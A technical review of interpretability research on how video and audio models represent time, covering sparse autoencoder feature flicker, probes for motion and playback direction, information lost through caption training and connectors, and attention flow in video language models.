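### Why features flicker

Researchers usually train a sparse autoencoder on video by pooling the patch vectors from all the frames and treating each one as a separate example. The autoencoder receives no information about which frame a vector came from, so its training doesn't reward it for representing a cup with the same features in different frames.

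The TopK design, which keeps only the K strongest features, can make this worse. Suppose K is 2 and a patch activates features for a hand, a cup and a table at strengths of 5.0, 3.1 and 3.0. The autoencoder keeps the hand and the cup. In the next frame, the light shifts slightly and the strengths become 5.0, 3.0 and 3.1, so the autoencoder keeps the hand and the table. The cup feature drops from 3.1 to zero, although its strength before selection fell by only 0.1.

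Lag-1 autocorrelation measures how well a feature's activation in one frame predicts its activation in the next. For activations a₁ to a_T with mean ā, it is

r₁ = Σₜ (aₜ − ā)(aₜ₊₁ − ā) / Σₜ (aₜ − ā)²

where the upper sum runs over neighbouring pairs of frames and the lower sum over all frames.

In an invented eight-frame clip, a cup enters in frame 5 and stays. A steady feature has activations of 0, 0, 0, 0, 4, 4, 4, 4, with a mean of 2. Six of the seven neighbouring pairs each contribute 4 to the numerator of r₁ and one contributes −4, for a total of 20. The denominator is 32, so r₁ is 0.625. A flickering feature has activations of 0, 0, 0, 0, 4, 0, 4, 0, with a mean of 1. Its numerator is −9 and its denominator is 24, so r₁ is −0.375.

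### Sparse autoencoders on DINOv2 and VideoMAE

*Interpreting Video Representations with Spatio-Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (Dokme and Vishwanath, April 2026) measured this effect in two encoders. DINOv2 processes each frame separately, while VideoMAE learned from video by reconstructing hidden patches. The clips came from Something-Something v2, which has 220,000 clips of hands manipulating objects, sorted into 174 action templates such as "Pushing [something] from left to right", and Kinetics-400, which covers 400 kinds of action in more varied settings. Most of the detailed results are for DINOv2 on 10,000 Something-Something clips, with 6,144 features, 64 of them active at a time.

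Standard training produced features that people could name. One responded to flat surfaces, whatever the action, and another to someone pushing an object off a table, most strongly at the hand. But few features matched a single action. Dokme and Vishwanath took the eight clips that most activated each of 50 top features and counted how many shared the most common action template. The average was 1.36, where the minimum of 1 means that all eight clips had different templates.

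The average lag-1 autocorrelation fell 36%, from 0.435 for DINOv2's activations to 0.277 for the sparse features. About 95% of the features were below 0.3, the study's threshold for coherence. Because the average is close to that threshold, many of these features may be only slightly below it.

Smoothing the features after training didn't help. Dokme and Vishwanath tried running averages, and choosing the top features from those active in either of two neighbouring frames. They say these methods improve coherence, but their results show otherwise. The best running average raised autocorrelation only from 0.277 to 0.280, and the other two versions lowered it. The accuracy of a probe that identified the action from the features fell from 19.1% to between 7.1% and 8.2%.

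The researchers attribute the flicker to TopK's abrupt cut-off, which is a plausible cause. When they replaced the cut-off with a more gradual selection rule, the probe recovered to 19.8%, but the autoencoder reconstructed the activations worse than a constant average would have, so the new rule was not a usable replacement.

The study also found that an encoder's monosemanticity score, which measures whether the inputs that activate a feature resemble each other, depends on whose vectors are used to judge resemblance. With each encoder's own vectors, VideoMAE's features averaged about 0.97 and DINOv2's about 0.36. When Dokme and Vishwanath used CLIP's vectors for both, every version of both encoders scored 0.67 or 0.68. The original gap is therefore weak evidence of which encoder is easier to interpret. The similar scores with CLIP don't show that the two are equally interpretable either,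 because a score that varies so little may be insensitive to real differences.

### Training neighbouring frames to agree

One remedy comes from work on text. *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues, 2025) added a training term that encourages some features to stay similar from one word to the next. Dokme and Vishwanath applied the idea to patches at the same position in neighbouring frames. They used a contrastive loss of the same form as CLIP's, which trains CLIP to pick out an image's own caption from many captions. Their loss trains the autoencoder to produce features for a patch that can be matched, among those of many other patches, to the features at the same position one frame later. Without the other patches, the autoencoder could satisfy the loss by giving every patch the same features.

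The second remedy is a nested design called Matryoshka, after the Russian dolls. The first 1,228 features, 20% of the total, must reconstruct the activation reasonably well by themselves, while the rest add detail. This is meant to make the first group learn broad, lasting content and the others learn fine texture.

| DINOv2 on Something-Something v2 | Variance reconstructed | Lag-1 autocorrelation | Probe accuracy |
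|---|---|---|---|
| Original activations | – | 0.435 | 17.4% |
| Standard autoencoder | 45.4% | 0.277 | 19.1% |
| Contrastive | 32.0% | 0.299 | 20.2% |
| Contrastive and nested | 33.4% | 0.360 | 20.4% |
| Contrastive and nested, tuned for coherence | 28.1% | 0.462 | 20.0% |

The contrastive loss alone recovered only about 14% of the lost autocorrelation. Adding the nested design raised this to about half, and tuning it for coherence raised the average autocorrelation above DINOv2's. But reconstruction got worse. The steadiest autoencoder left almost 72% of the variance unexplained, so it may have gained coherence partly by leaving out whatever changes quickly.

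On these clips, the remedies didn't reduce probe accuracy, but they made the probe depend on fewer features. Removing the ten features it weighted most heavily lowered accuracy from 20.2% to 10.9% with the contrastive version, but only from 19.1% to 18.1% with the standard one. This shows what the probe relies on, but not what the encoder or a language model connected to it would use.

The contrastive loss also helped only under certain conditions. It made little difference to the probe's accuracy on VideoMAE, which had already learned from video, and in the eighth of DINOv2's 12 layers it lowered accuracy from 11.3% to 2.4%. On Kinetics-400, the probe reached 33.3% with DINOv2's original activations, 28.3% with the standard autoencoder and 30.5% with the contrastive version. This result is probably weaker because cameras move more in Kinetics-400. If the camera pans, the same position in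 the next frame shows something else, and the loss rewards the autoencoder for representing two different things similarly.

### Should features be smooth?

Features that change slowly have high autocorrelation, but many important events are sudden. Suppose a feature responds only to the moment a cup hits the floor, with activations of 0, 0, 0, 4, 0, 0, 0, 0. Its r₁ is −0.16, so it would look faulty if judged by smoothness alone, even though it may detect the impact perfectly.

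Objects in natural video seem to change mostly in small steps, with occasional large jumps, as Klindt, Schott and colleagues (2020) found in *Towards Nonlinear Disentanglement in Natural Data with Temporal Sparse Coding*. A method designed only for small steps will blur the jumps.

Bhalla and colleagues apply their loss only to a high-level group of features, leaving the others free to change at every word. Dokme and Vishwanath calculate similarity over all the features, so their loss also discourages rapid changes in features that represent brief events.

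Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, take the separation further. They argue that standard sparse autoencoders implicitly assume that the features at one moment are independent of those at the next. Their alternative splits each activation into a part that earlier activations can predict and a part that is new:

xₜ = x_predictable,ₜ + x_new,ₜ

The method then applies the sparsity requirement only to the new part. When the language model Gemma-2-2B processed stories, the predictable part stayed similar within an event and changed at the boundary between events. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, the predictable part scored 0.75 against the slow component of the model's activations, while standard autoencoders scored 0.35 to 0.37. The new part scored 0.75 against the fast component.

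These experiments used text, so they don't show that the split works on video. But they suggest a better goal than smoothness: a feature should change when the content changes and stay steady otherwise. Testing whether a feature does this requires knowing when the content changed.

### State changes in V-JEPA 2

Human annotations can supply that timing. *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable Egocentric State-Change Features in Frozen V-JEPA Representations* (Tjitrahardja, 2026) used them to study V-JEPA 2, a video encoder from Meta trained to predict the representations of hidden parts of a video. The study used 5,000 eight-second clips from Ego4D, a collection of first-person video. In half the clips an object changed state, for example in shape or texture, and annotators had marked the frame where the change began.

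Tjitrahardja trained a TopK autoencoder with 16,384 features, 32 of them active for each vector. A probe on these features reached an AUC of 0.751 at detecting whether a clip contained a state change, compared with 0.702 for a probe on V-JEPA 2's own activations. The sparse features clearly retained relevant information, but it is uncertain whether they made it easier to extract, because the two probes used different training procedures and the comparison rests on a single split of the data.

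To find features related to the change itself, Tjitrahardja divided each clip into 32 steps of a quarter of a second. For each feature, the study compared average activation within two steps of the annotated moment with activation in the rest of the clip. Of the ten features with the largest increase, five received a description:

- a hand handling a nearby object or material
- a hand repositioning an object it holds
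- a hand approaching an object before contact
- a hand applying force
- a hand moving an object or tool downwards

The other five were ambiguous. The ten features that were weakest near the annotated moment mostly peaked during continuing activity with no abrupt change.

The descriptions concern hands and handling, which often accompany a state change but also occur without one. Each is based on only five clips, which Tjitrahardja chose because the feature peaked near the annotated moment. The close timing in those clips is therefore a result of the selection.

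Across 1,000 clips, the time of a feature's peak correlated only weakly with the annotated moment. The strongest rank correlation was −0.15. Tjitrahardja takes the weak correlations as a sign that the features respond to what is visible rather than to a fixed point in the clip. But a feature that always peaked halfway through would also have a correlation near zero, and if state changes tended to happen near the middle, it would still be more active around them on average. Swapping the annotated times between clips would test this. Tjitrahardja lists such a control as future work, along with removing features to measure their effect.

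The encoder's design may explain some of the mismatch. V-JEPA 2 lets information pass between all the frames of a clip, so a vector for an early frame can contain information about a later event. A feature could be active before the change begins and still represent it.

### Static and dynamic information

An older question is whether video models represent change at all. *A Deeper Dive Into What Deep Spatiotemporal Networks Encode*, a 2022 conference paper, introduced a way to measure this. Kowal, Siam and colleagues (2022) extended the method to more tasks in *Quantifying and Learning Static vs. Dynamic Information in Deep Spatiotemporal Networks*. They call information static if a single frame can supply it, as with colour, and dynamic if it requires several frames, as with motion.

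Kowal and colleagues tested each unit with two kinds of video pair. In the first, both videos had the same frames in a different order, so they shared only static information. In the second, the videos had the same motion but different colours and textures. The researchers classified a unit as static if its activations had a correlation above 0.5 across the first kind of pair but not the second, and as dynamic if the reverse was true. If the correlation was high for both, they classified the unit as encoding static and dynamic information jointly. Changing a video's colours and textures leaves the outlines of objects largely intact, so the test doesn't fully separate static from dynamic information.

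Most of the models, including some built for video, were biased towards static information, and so were datasets. Diving48's designers meant it to test motion, with dives that differ by as little as one rotation, but models trained on shuffled frames still did relatively well on it. Shuffling hurt accuracy much more on Something-Something v2, which makes that dataset a better choice for studying change, though any single clip may still be recognisable from one frame. *SemanticMoments* (2026) argues that training models to reconstruct or predict hidden parts of a video still rewards them for preserving appearance.

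*Understanding Video Transformers via Universal Concept Discovery* (Kowal, Dave and colleagues, 2024) looks for concepts instead of counting units. Its method divides a model's activations into connected regions that extend through space and time, then groups similar regions from different videos. The resulting concepts tend to persist partly because they are built from regions that already extend through time, whereas a standard sparse autoencoder has to find the same feature again in every frame. The method has difficulty with anything not confined to one area, such as camera movement.

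It found concepts that followed an object while another object hid it. In three of four models, it found concepts that picked out a container before something fell into it. One of those models was trained only to reconstruct video, without labels for objects or actions.

The researchers tested whether models used the concepts by masking many at once, because masking one had little effect. They then used the results to rank attention heads in VideoMAE. Removing the least important third of the heads raised accuracy on six kinds of spilling and pouring from 37.1% to 41.4%. The ranking evidently captured something the model needed for these actions, but a concept useful for recognizing spilling could still be static, such as the container.

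*Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (Joseph, Garrido and colleagues, including Kowal, 2026) later looked at motion more directly, by training probes on V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAE-v2 using videos of a moving ball. The probes could read the ball's speed from the earliest layers, but its direction only from about a third of the way through the network. Disrupting short-range attention at that depth cut the variance in direction that a probe could explain from 97% to 14%, while accuracy at classifying still images fell only from 33.7% to 33.1%.

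Direction was also spread across about 40 to 50 dimensions. When the researchers tried to change it along one dimension, their probe still read a direction more than 80 degrees from the target. Changing all the dimensions together at one layer reduced the error to less than half a degree. A sparse autoencoder may therefore have no single feature for "moving left", even if its features are steady over time.

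### A test that static features should fail

Probing can't establish whether such a representation encodes motion. If a ball moves left, one feature may respond to "ball at the centre" and another to "ball left of centre", and a probe that reads both could predict the direction even if no feature represents motion. *Detecting Temporal Concepts in Video Transformers via a No-False-Positives Test* (Li, Ren and Shakhnarovich, 2026) presents a test designed to rule out this possibility for individual features.

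They made 3,000 videos of a white ball on a plain grey background, so only the ball's position varied between frames. They chose the starting positions so that the ball was equally likely to be anywhere on the screen in every frame. Some balls therefore had to start off screen, and some never came into view. If every ball had started in the centre, a static feature for the edges of the screen would have become more active over time and could have been mistaken for a motion feature.

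Let ψₜ be the feature's activation at the ball's patch in frame t, and τₜ a property of the motion, such as speed. For each video, the test computes the covariance

C = (1/T) Σₜ ψₜ(τₜ − τ̄)

where τ̄ is the property's mean over the T frames. For a static feature, the average of ψₜ over all starting positions is the same number μ in every frame. The average of C is therefore (μ/T) Σₜ(τₜ − τ̄), which is zero because deviations from a mean add up to zero. If the measured average differs significantly from zero, the feature isn't static.

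DINOv2 was the control, since it processes frames separately and can't represent motion. The test flagged none of its features. In the final layers of the video models, it flagged 172 of 6,144 sparse features in VideoMAE, 62 of 8,192 in V-JEPA 2, and 13 of 6,144 in TimeSformer, another video encoder. Most of the features never responded to the ball videos, so these small shares don't mean that motion is rare in the models. Li and colleagues avoided the TopK design because of the flicker that Dokme and Vishwanath had found.

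A flagged feature may still mostly represent appearance. In artificial data, the test began to detect directions when motion made up 0.001% of their squared length. The test also doesn't identify which property of motion a feature represents. If the balls' motion tended to change over a clip, the test could flag a feature that tracked only the frame number, because such a feature would not count as static. Comparison with DINOv2 can't rule out this explanation, because DINOv2 has no frame numbers to track.

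Li and colleagues then removed the flagged features' directions from the activations and measured how well the models recognised actions in Something-Something v2. For comparison, they removed the same number of features that showed little relation to the ball's motion, and the same number of random ones.

| Model | Nothing removed | Flagged features removed | Static features removed | Random features removed |
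|---|---|---|---|---|
| VideoMAE, fine-tuned | 62.9% | 57.2% | 60.2% | 60.2% |
| V-JEPA 2 | 68.1% | 57.8% | 54.0% | 56.2% |
| TimeSformer | 49.5% | 46.0% | 45.5% | 49.0% |

There would be good evidence that a model uses a feature to represent change if the feature passed a test that controls for appearance and removing it harmed judgments about change more than removing other features does. Only the fine-tuned VideoMAE shows this pattern, and the difference is three points. The test may have missed features for kinds of motion that a single ball can't show. Li and colleagues suggest that the classifier at the end of a model can compare static features across frames, as it must when DINOv2 recognises these actions. A model could then answer correctly about movement even if no feature in its encoder represented movement.

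## What is lost when temporal signals are fitted to language

Encoders such as V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAE record at least some motion. In a video language model, that information still has to pass through a connector to reach the language model, and many encoders are first trained on captions. Han, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Arrow of Time*, followed one temporal property, whether a clip is playing forwards or backwards, along this path.

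A film of a glass shattering looks wrong in reverse, although both versions contain the same frames. One test set for telling forward from reversed video has 424 clips of physically or causally irreversible events, each about three seconds long, and shows each event in both directions. People got 89.2% right, while GPT-4o scored 52.6% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 59.9%, compared with 50% for guessing. Newer models have since replaced both.

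### Reading direction from the encoder

Han and colleagues first set the language model aside and trained a probe on the encoder alone. For each clip, the encoder produces one vector per patch and time step. Stacking these vectors as the rows of a matrix H, the probe computes

r = softmax((qW_Q)(HW_K)ᵀ / √d) HW_V

where q is a learned query, the W's are learned matrices and d is the length of the vectors. The result r is a weighted average of the transformed vectors, and a small network converts it into probabilities for "forwards" and "backwards". Researchers call this an attentive probe because it learns which vectors deserve the most weight. The encoder stays frozen, so training the probe can't add information to it.

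The training data were about 169,000 clips from Something-Something v2, a collection of videos of hands manipulating objects. Han and colleagues reversed a random half of the clips and took 16 frames from every clip.

| Encoder | Processes frames | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA, larger version | jointly | 88.8% |
| V-JEPA, smaller version | jointly | 85.0% |
| InternVideo2, before training on captions | jointly | 81.1% |
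| InternVideo2, after training on captions | jointly | 49.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL's encoder | mostly separately | 50.7% |
| Qwen2-VL's encoder | mostly separately | 49.5% |
| DINOv2 | separately | 50.0% |

With 424 clips, the sampling error on a score near 89% is about 1.5 points, so the larger V-JEPA encoder was roughly as accurate as people.

The scores near 50% are harder to interpret. The probe, as Han and colleagues describe it, has no marker for which frame a vector came from. Suppose a clip has two frames, a whole glass and a broken glass, which the encoder turns into vectors A and B. If the encoder processes frames separately, it produces the same two vectors whether the clip plays forward or backward. A probe that gives A a weight of 0.3 and B a weight of 0.7 then computes 0.3A + 0.7B both times (leaving out the learned transformation) and returns the same answer. That answer is right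 for one version and wrong for the other, so the accuracy is exactly 50%. DINOv2's score may therefore follow from the design of the probe. The probe tests whether single vectors record direction, not whether someone could work it out by comparing frames in order.

A probe that receives the frames in order can give a different result. *Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models* (Sethuraman, Khosla and colleagues, 2026) averaged the patches within each frame of Qwen2.5-VL's encoder but kept the frames in order. Its probe reached 73.1% at the encoder and 71.3% after the connector. Han and colleagues got 50.7% from the same encoder, probably mainly because their probe lacked the frame order, though the two studies also used different clips. In Qwen2.5-VL, direction seems to become unreadable later, when the language model combines the frames.

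### Two losses in InternVideo2

InternVideo2's encoder first learned to reconstruct hidden parts of videos, using representations from other video models as targets. It then learned from captioned videos and images, mainly through a matching loss like CLIP's. The probe's accuracy fell from 81.1% after the first stage to 49.5% after the second.

The complete model, InternVideo2VL, connects the second version of the encoder to a language model. It scored 50.0% on the test. Han and colleagues then trained it on direction questions made from the same clips they had used for the probe, and it still scored 50.0%.

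InternVideo2VL's connector is a Q-Former, a type of resampler. Each of its slots can mix vectors from the first frame with vectors from the last, and the order of the slots doesn't have to follow the order of events. The Q-Former could therefore lose direction even if the encoder had recorded it. But the encoder had already learned from captions, so we can't tell from the model's score whether the Q-Former lost direction or the encoder never recorded it.

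Han and colleagues separated them by trying several connectors with both versions of the encoder. The encoder produces 16 time steps with a 16 by 16 grid of patches in each, or 4,096 vectors. One connector averages neighbouring patches but keeps all the time steps apart. With a budget of 256 visual tokens, it passes on 16 time steps with a 4 by 4 grid in each. Another also averages across time, and with the same budget it passes on 4 time steps with an 8 by 8 grid in each. Both connectors end with a small two-layer network.

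| Connector | Visual tokens | Encoder before captions | Encoder after captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-Former | 256 or 1,024 | near 50% | near 50% |
| Averages across time | 256 | 78.8% | 63.9% |
| Averages across time | 1,024 | 91.8% | 70.3% |
| Keeps time steps apart | 256 | 92.0% | 68.2% |
| Keeps time steps apart | 1,024 | 95.1% | 73.1% |

Before the encoder was trained on captions, keeping time steps separate instead of averaging them added 13.2 points at 256 tokens but only 3.3 points at 1,024. More tokens can apparently make up for most of what averaging removes. Training the encoder on captions lowered scores by 15 to 24 points with every connector that worked at all.

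Another possible explanation for the Q-Former's failure is that it had too little training. Han and colleagues trained the connectors from scratch, and a Q-Former has much more to learn than a connector that mostly averages. InternVideo2VL's own Q-Former had far more training and also failed, but it was attached to the weaker encoder. A well-trained Q-Former might do better on the original encoder.

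The table also gives evidence against the idea that training on captions erases direction. The probe could not recover direction from the final layer of the caption-trained encoder, but a language model that received the same layer's output answered 73.1% of the questions correctly, so the information must have been there in some form. The language model has far more capacity than the probe and receives the time steps in order, which may explain the difference. Order alone isn't enough, though, because the Qwen models also receive frames in order and stayed near 50% after training on the same questions.

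### Where the encoder changes

Han and colleagues trained a separate probe on each layer to find where the two versions of the encoder diverge. For selected layers, they also trained a connector and language model on that layer's output.

Before training on captions, the probe's accuracy at reading direction was near chance in the first layers, rose quickly from the fifth and approached human level by the fifteenth. The language model needed much later layers, and its accuracy stayed near chance until layer 25, then rose sharply and eventually passed the human score. The probe could therefore read direction about ten layers before the language model could learn to use it.

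After training on captions, direction still became readable in the early layers, but the probe's accuracy dropped markedly after layer 25 and was close to chance at the last layer. Caption training seems to have left the early processing of motion largely intact and changed what the last layers pass on. Han and colleagues suggest that this training makes temporal information less explicit.

The late decline also appeared in probes trained on two other video collections, although the results were weaker with Kinetics-400. Its clips last almost ten seconds on average, so 16 frames are about 0.6 seconds apart, compared with 0.25 seconds in Something-Something v2. A caption-trained encoder with six billion parameters instead of one billion reached a higher peak and held it for more layers, but also fell towards chance at the end.

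These results all come from one family of encoders. The second stage of training also added new data, and the study has no comparison in which the encoder trained for just as long on new videos without captions. Some of the decline could therefore come from the extra training itself.

### Testing the diagnosis with a repair

Qwen2.5-VL (49.3%) and InternVideo2VL (50.0%) failed in the same way, judging only by their answers. A score near 50% could mean that the encoder never represented direction, that the connector lost it, or that the language model didn't use it. Han and colleagues looked inside InternVideo2VL and found that its encoder had once represented direction clearly. This also let them identify two parts to replace.

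A new model combined the encoder that had not learned from captions with a connector that keeps all 16 time steps, with an 8 by 8 grid in each. The encoder was kept frozen, the connector was trained from scratch, and the language model, Qwen2.5-7B, was adjusted slightly. The model scored 98.1% after training on about one million general examples as well as the questions about direction.

The same design scored 50.7% without training on the questions about direction. The original InternVideo2VL, which had that training but not the new design, scored 50.0%. Information about direction was available to the repaired model, but the model needed training to use it in its answers. When Han and colleagues used the caption-trained encoder in the new model, accuracy was 82.6%, so the choice of encoder still mattered after the other improvements.

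Replacing the encoder and connector made training effective, which confirms that they had been limiting the model. It's less clear what the model learned. It scored almost nine points above the human participants, but unlike them it had practised on a very large number of reversed clips. Reversed files can also contain traces of video compression that people don't notice, and Han and colleagues don't report a control for such cues. Performance improved somewhat on other tasks, by up to 6.0 points on a test of direction in captions and up to 1.3 points on a broader test of temporal reasoning. Scores on two general video benchmarks changed by between −1.0 and +1.9 points.

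### Pitch, voice and style in speech

Speech encoders have a similar problem, because a transcript records the words but not how the speaker said them. In *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) review evidence that encoders trained for speech recognition suppress pitch, volume and speaker information in their deeper layers. They describe language as a lossy code and argue that a model trained to produce that code discards information the code can't carry.

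The review cites *Do Audio LLMs Listen or Read?* (Pang, Chaubey and Soleymani, 2026), whose findings are narrower. Pang and colleagues created 2,000 clips in which the words contradict the voice, for example an elderly-sounding speaker who claims to be a child. They then trained probes on every second layer of Audio Flamingo 3, a language model that accepts sound. For comparisons of pitch, volume, speed and vocal range, the probes were more accurate in early or middle encoder layers than in the last one, and accuracy often dropped again at the connector. The paper doesn't report such a decline for the speaker's identity, which became easier to detect in the deeper layers of the language model.

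Other studies support the finding on pitch, but not the broader claim that everything except the words is lost. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (2026) reports that a probe's score for pitch fell from 0.63 to 0.48 across the layers of Qwen2-Audio. By contrast, *Beyond Transcription* (2025) reports that the speaker's gender was most readable at layer 25 of the 32 in Whisper's encoder, with 94.6% accuracy, and accent at layer 22, with 97.0%. Whisper is trained for speech recognition, which rewards getting the words right regardless of who is speaking.

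Speaking style even becomes easier to decode in deeper layers. *Heard but Not Heeded* (Koduru, Singh and colleagues, 2026) used recordings of the same sentences in seven styles, including whispering, laughing and sad speech. In four models, a probe's accuracy at identifying the style rose from 47–55% at the start of the encoder to 82–85% in its last third (chance was 14.3%). In the two models with a separate connector, accuracy was still 78–81% after the connector, even though it had rearranged the vectors considerably. The larger loss was in the models' answers, which named the style correctly only 20–54% of the time.

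The results may be mixed partly because these properties depend on time in different ways. Someone can recognise a whisper from almost any part of a recording, whereas the pitch task requires identifying the order of low, medium and high segments. Both Koduru and colleagues and Pang and colleagues averaged the vectors over time before training their probes, so a probe could recover the order only if the vectors themselves encoded it. The decline could therefore mean that each vector contains less information about its position in the recording, even if it still encodes pitch.

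Pang and colleagues also tested their diagnosis with a repair. Instead of passing on only the last encoder layer, their connector combines several:

Z = Σₗ αₗ Pₗ(Hₗ)

Here Hₗ is the output of layer l, Pₗ converts it for the language model, and the weights αₗ depend on the question, so a question about pitch can give more weight to middle layers. Audio Flamingo 3's accuracy on the contradictory clips rose from 17.40% to 60.00% with the new connector and further training, and to 34.80% with further training alone. Another round of training, which rewarded correct answers over incorrect ones, raised the 60.00% to 65.20%.

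As in the video study, access to the information wasn't enough. When the researchers added middle layers without training the language model, accuracy reached at most 20.80%. The combined connector didn't help with every task. Accuracy on speed comparisons was 81.0% after further training with the ordinary connector and 63.5% with the combined one.

### Time series, plots and captions

A time series is a sequence of measurements over time, such as a patient's heart signal. In *Time Series, Vision, and Language*, Yashwante and Yu (2026) tested how well time series can be represented in the same vector space as images and text. They froze a separately trained encoder for each type of data, then trained small networks to bring the vectors of matching inputs closer together, using a loss like CLIP's.

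Before this training, the vectors from different encoders were almost at right angles. This is weak evidence against the hypothesis that models converge on a shared representation, because separately trained networks can encode the same information along different axes.

After training, Yashwante and Yu subtracted the average cosine similarity of mismatched pairs from that of matching pairs. The difference was 0.72 for time series and images, 0.64 for images and text, and 0.57 for time series and text. The images had a large advantage because they were line plots of the time series, which can show every rise and fall, while even a good caption mentions only some of them.

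Alignment improved as the researchers moved from a few phrases to full captions, but training on captions with twice as much information changed the margins by at most 0.01. Including the plots in training brought time series and text closer together. Heart recordings paired with clinical reports aligned less well with text than series paired with direct descriptions, probably because a diagnosis doesn't describe the shape of the signal.

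These results concern how well the signals match, not how much information each encoder retains. The time-series encoder was frozen, so it lost no information during the experiment, and Yashwante and Yu didn't probe the shared vectors for particular temporal details. Even the strong match with images was coarse. On the main dataset, the best of five configurations ranked the correct counterpart first in only about 7% of searches between series and plots.

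### Is language the cause?

The arrow-of-time study is the only one of these that compares the same encoder before and after training on captions. It found that much less information about the direction of time could be read from the encoder after training. The matching loss used in training is a plausible cause. Ordinary captioned videos all run forwards, so an encoder can usually pick out the right caption without representing direction. It needs direction only to separate captions such as "opening a drawer" and "closing a drawer", and these may seldom appear in the same batch.

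If this is right, what an encoder keeps should depend on what the accompanying text describes. The audio encoder CLAP provides some support for this. It learned by matching recordings to written descriptions, much as InternVideo2 did with videos, but descriptions of sounds often mention their acoustic qualities. In Pang and colleagues' probing tests, CLAP preserved acoustic information in its deeper layers, unlike the other encoders. Audio Flamingo 2, which uses a CLAP-based encoder, also had the highest accuracy on the contradictory clips among the 12 existing models they tested, at 30.85%. However, much of its lead comes from scoring 99% on the speaker's gender.

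In the same tests, the decline in deeper layers also appeared in HuBERT, a speech encoder trained on recordings without transcripts. This further weakens the case that fitting signals to language causes the loss. Deep layers may lose fine acoustic detail whenever training rewards more abstract representations, whether or not the targets are words.

Speech-recognition encoders can also keep temporal information that transcripts leave out. In *How Much Prosody Does Your ASR Encoder Already Know*, Sharon, Hacioglu and Stolcke (2026) trained detectors to recognise when a speaker on a telephone call had finished. They measured how much 41 hand-built features, such as pitch, loudness and pauses, improved each detector. The features raised the AUC by 0.092, from 0.685, when the detector used a basic representation of the sound. They raised it by only 0.006, from 0.893, when the detector used the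 last layer of a speech-recognition encoder. Most of that smaller gain came from differences between speakers rather than the timing of their speech.

The encoder could instead have been relying on the words, since a completed sentence is a good sign that someone has finished speaking. But Sharon and colleagues also tried to reconstruct the hand-built features from the encoder's vectors, and report that the results supported the same conclusion. The features stopped being very useful after the encoder's first block of layers, long before its output resembled a transcript.

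Training on language can therefore make temporal details harder to read, but these studies don't show that it generally removes them. To test this directly, researchers could train three copies of one video encoder on the same clips, some of them reversed. One copy would learn from captions that distinguish forward clips from reversed ones, another from captions that don't, and the third without captions.

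## How a language model combines frames into an account of events

The encoder and connector can lose information about time before the language model receives it, as Han and colleagues found for the direction of playback. The remaining information reaches the language model as a sequence of visual tokens, grouped by frame. If the encoder processed each frame separately, no single token represents a change, so the language model has to compare frames to tell whether someone put a jacket on or took it off.

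### Blocking attention between frames

In *Map the Flow*, Kim and colleagues started with LLaVA-NeXT-7B, a model that had learned only from still images. They trained its connector and language model on about 874,000 video examples and left its encoder, a version of CLIP, frozen. This let them compare the model before and after video training.

The questions came from five tasks in TVBench, a multiple-choice test intended to require more than a single frame. The researchers kept only the questions the model answered correctly. They used attention knockout to stop visual tokens from attending to earlier frames, in nine neighbouring layers at a time. In the video-trained model, blocking the early to middle layers lowered the probability of the correct answer on all five tasks. Blocking had little effect on the original image model on most of the tasks, so training on video seems to have taught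 the model to combine frames.

The researchers also blocked these links throughout the first or second half of the 32 layers and measured the loss of accuracy.

| Task | Options | First half blocked | Second half blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing between opposite actions | 2 | −24.1 points | −0.5 |
| Saying which action came first | 2 | −20.2 | −0.7 |
| Giving the order of two scenes | 2 | −18.0 | −0.8 |
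| Giving an object's direction of movement | 4 | −44.8 | −1.7 |
| Counting moving objects | 4 | −60.8 | −1.2 |

Accuracy on these questions was 100% before the intervention, so a model that was only guessing would lose 50 percentage points with two options and 75 with four. The actual losses were about 36% to 81% of those amounts, a narrower spread than the raw figures suggest. The model still gave the right order of scenes 82% of the time. One likely reason is that the question's words could still attend to every frame and compare them.

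When the model answered in its own words, the block sometimes reversed the meaning of its answer. One answer changed from a purple sphere moving right to one moving left, and another from a person standing up to a person sitting on a chair.

Keeping only correct answers does not remove lucky guesses. The model scored 51.5% on TVBench, where random guessing scores about 31.5%. If the model either knew an answer or guessed at random, more than 40% of its correct answers would have been guesses. The share may be smaller on these five tasks, but guesses probably make the results less clear.

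### From the frames to the answer

Kim and colleagues used the same method to find in which layers information reaches the text. In the seven-billion-parameter model, frames exchange information mainly in layers 6 to 15. Visual information passes to the question in layers 6 to 20, and information from the question passes to the last position in layers 16 to 25. The probability of the correct option starts to rise sharply around layer 20.

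Most of what the last position receives comes from the words of the correct option, such as "wear jacket". Blocking its access to the wrong option made the correct answer more likely, probably because the choice became easier. Visual information reaches the option mostly directly in questions about opposite actions or the order of scenes, but in questions about moving objects it first passes through the part of the question that names the object.

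The researchers conclude that the model connects video and language at words about time. They support this with attention maps in which "begins" attends to the relevant object at the start of a clip and "ends" attends to objects at the end. When attention between frames was blocked, both words attended to whatever was closest in the sequence. However, the maps are selected examples, and the knockout tests treat each option as a whole. An option such as "put down the blanket" contains both an action and an object, so these tests can't separate the effect of the action words from that of the object words.

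To check the whole account, the researchers kept only the attention links they had found to be important. This removed 58% of the links, including every link from the frames to the last position. Accuracy fell from 51.5% to 51.2% on TVBench and from 30.2% to 29.2% on a second test of temporal reasoning. Removing the same number of links at random lowered the scores to 40.1% and 23.1%. Three other models also kept their performance.

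This is good evidence that the remaining links are sufficient, but random removal is a weak comparison. It reduced the accuracy of one model, VideoLLaMA3, to 22.2% on TVBench, well below chance, so it may have damaged the model's ability to give any valid answer. A stronger comparison would remove the same number of links from other continuous ranges of layers.

The account also helps to show where mistakes arise. When the model chose the wrong action, information moved from the video to the question and then to the last position, much as it did when the model answered correctly. In some cases, blocking attention between frames lowered the probability of the wrong answer, which suggests the model had combined the frames badly. In others, it raised that probability, which suggests the model was relying on how single frames looked.

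### Longer videos and open questions

Most of these experiments used eight frames and a list of possible answers. Without the list, the prompt contains no correct option in which information could collect. When Kim and colleagues removed the options and asked the model to complete a sentence, visual information came together at the last position instead. In longer answers, verbs the model had already written increasingly took over this role. For example, after the model wrote that a boy "swings" a bat, it used information from that word to predict "runs".

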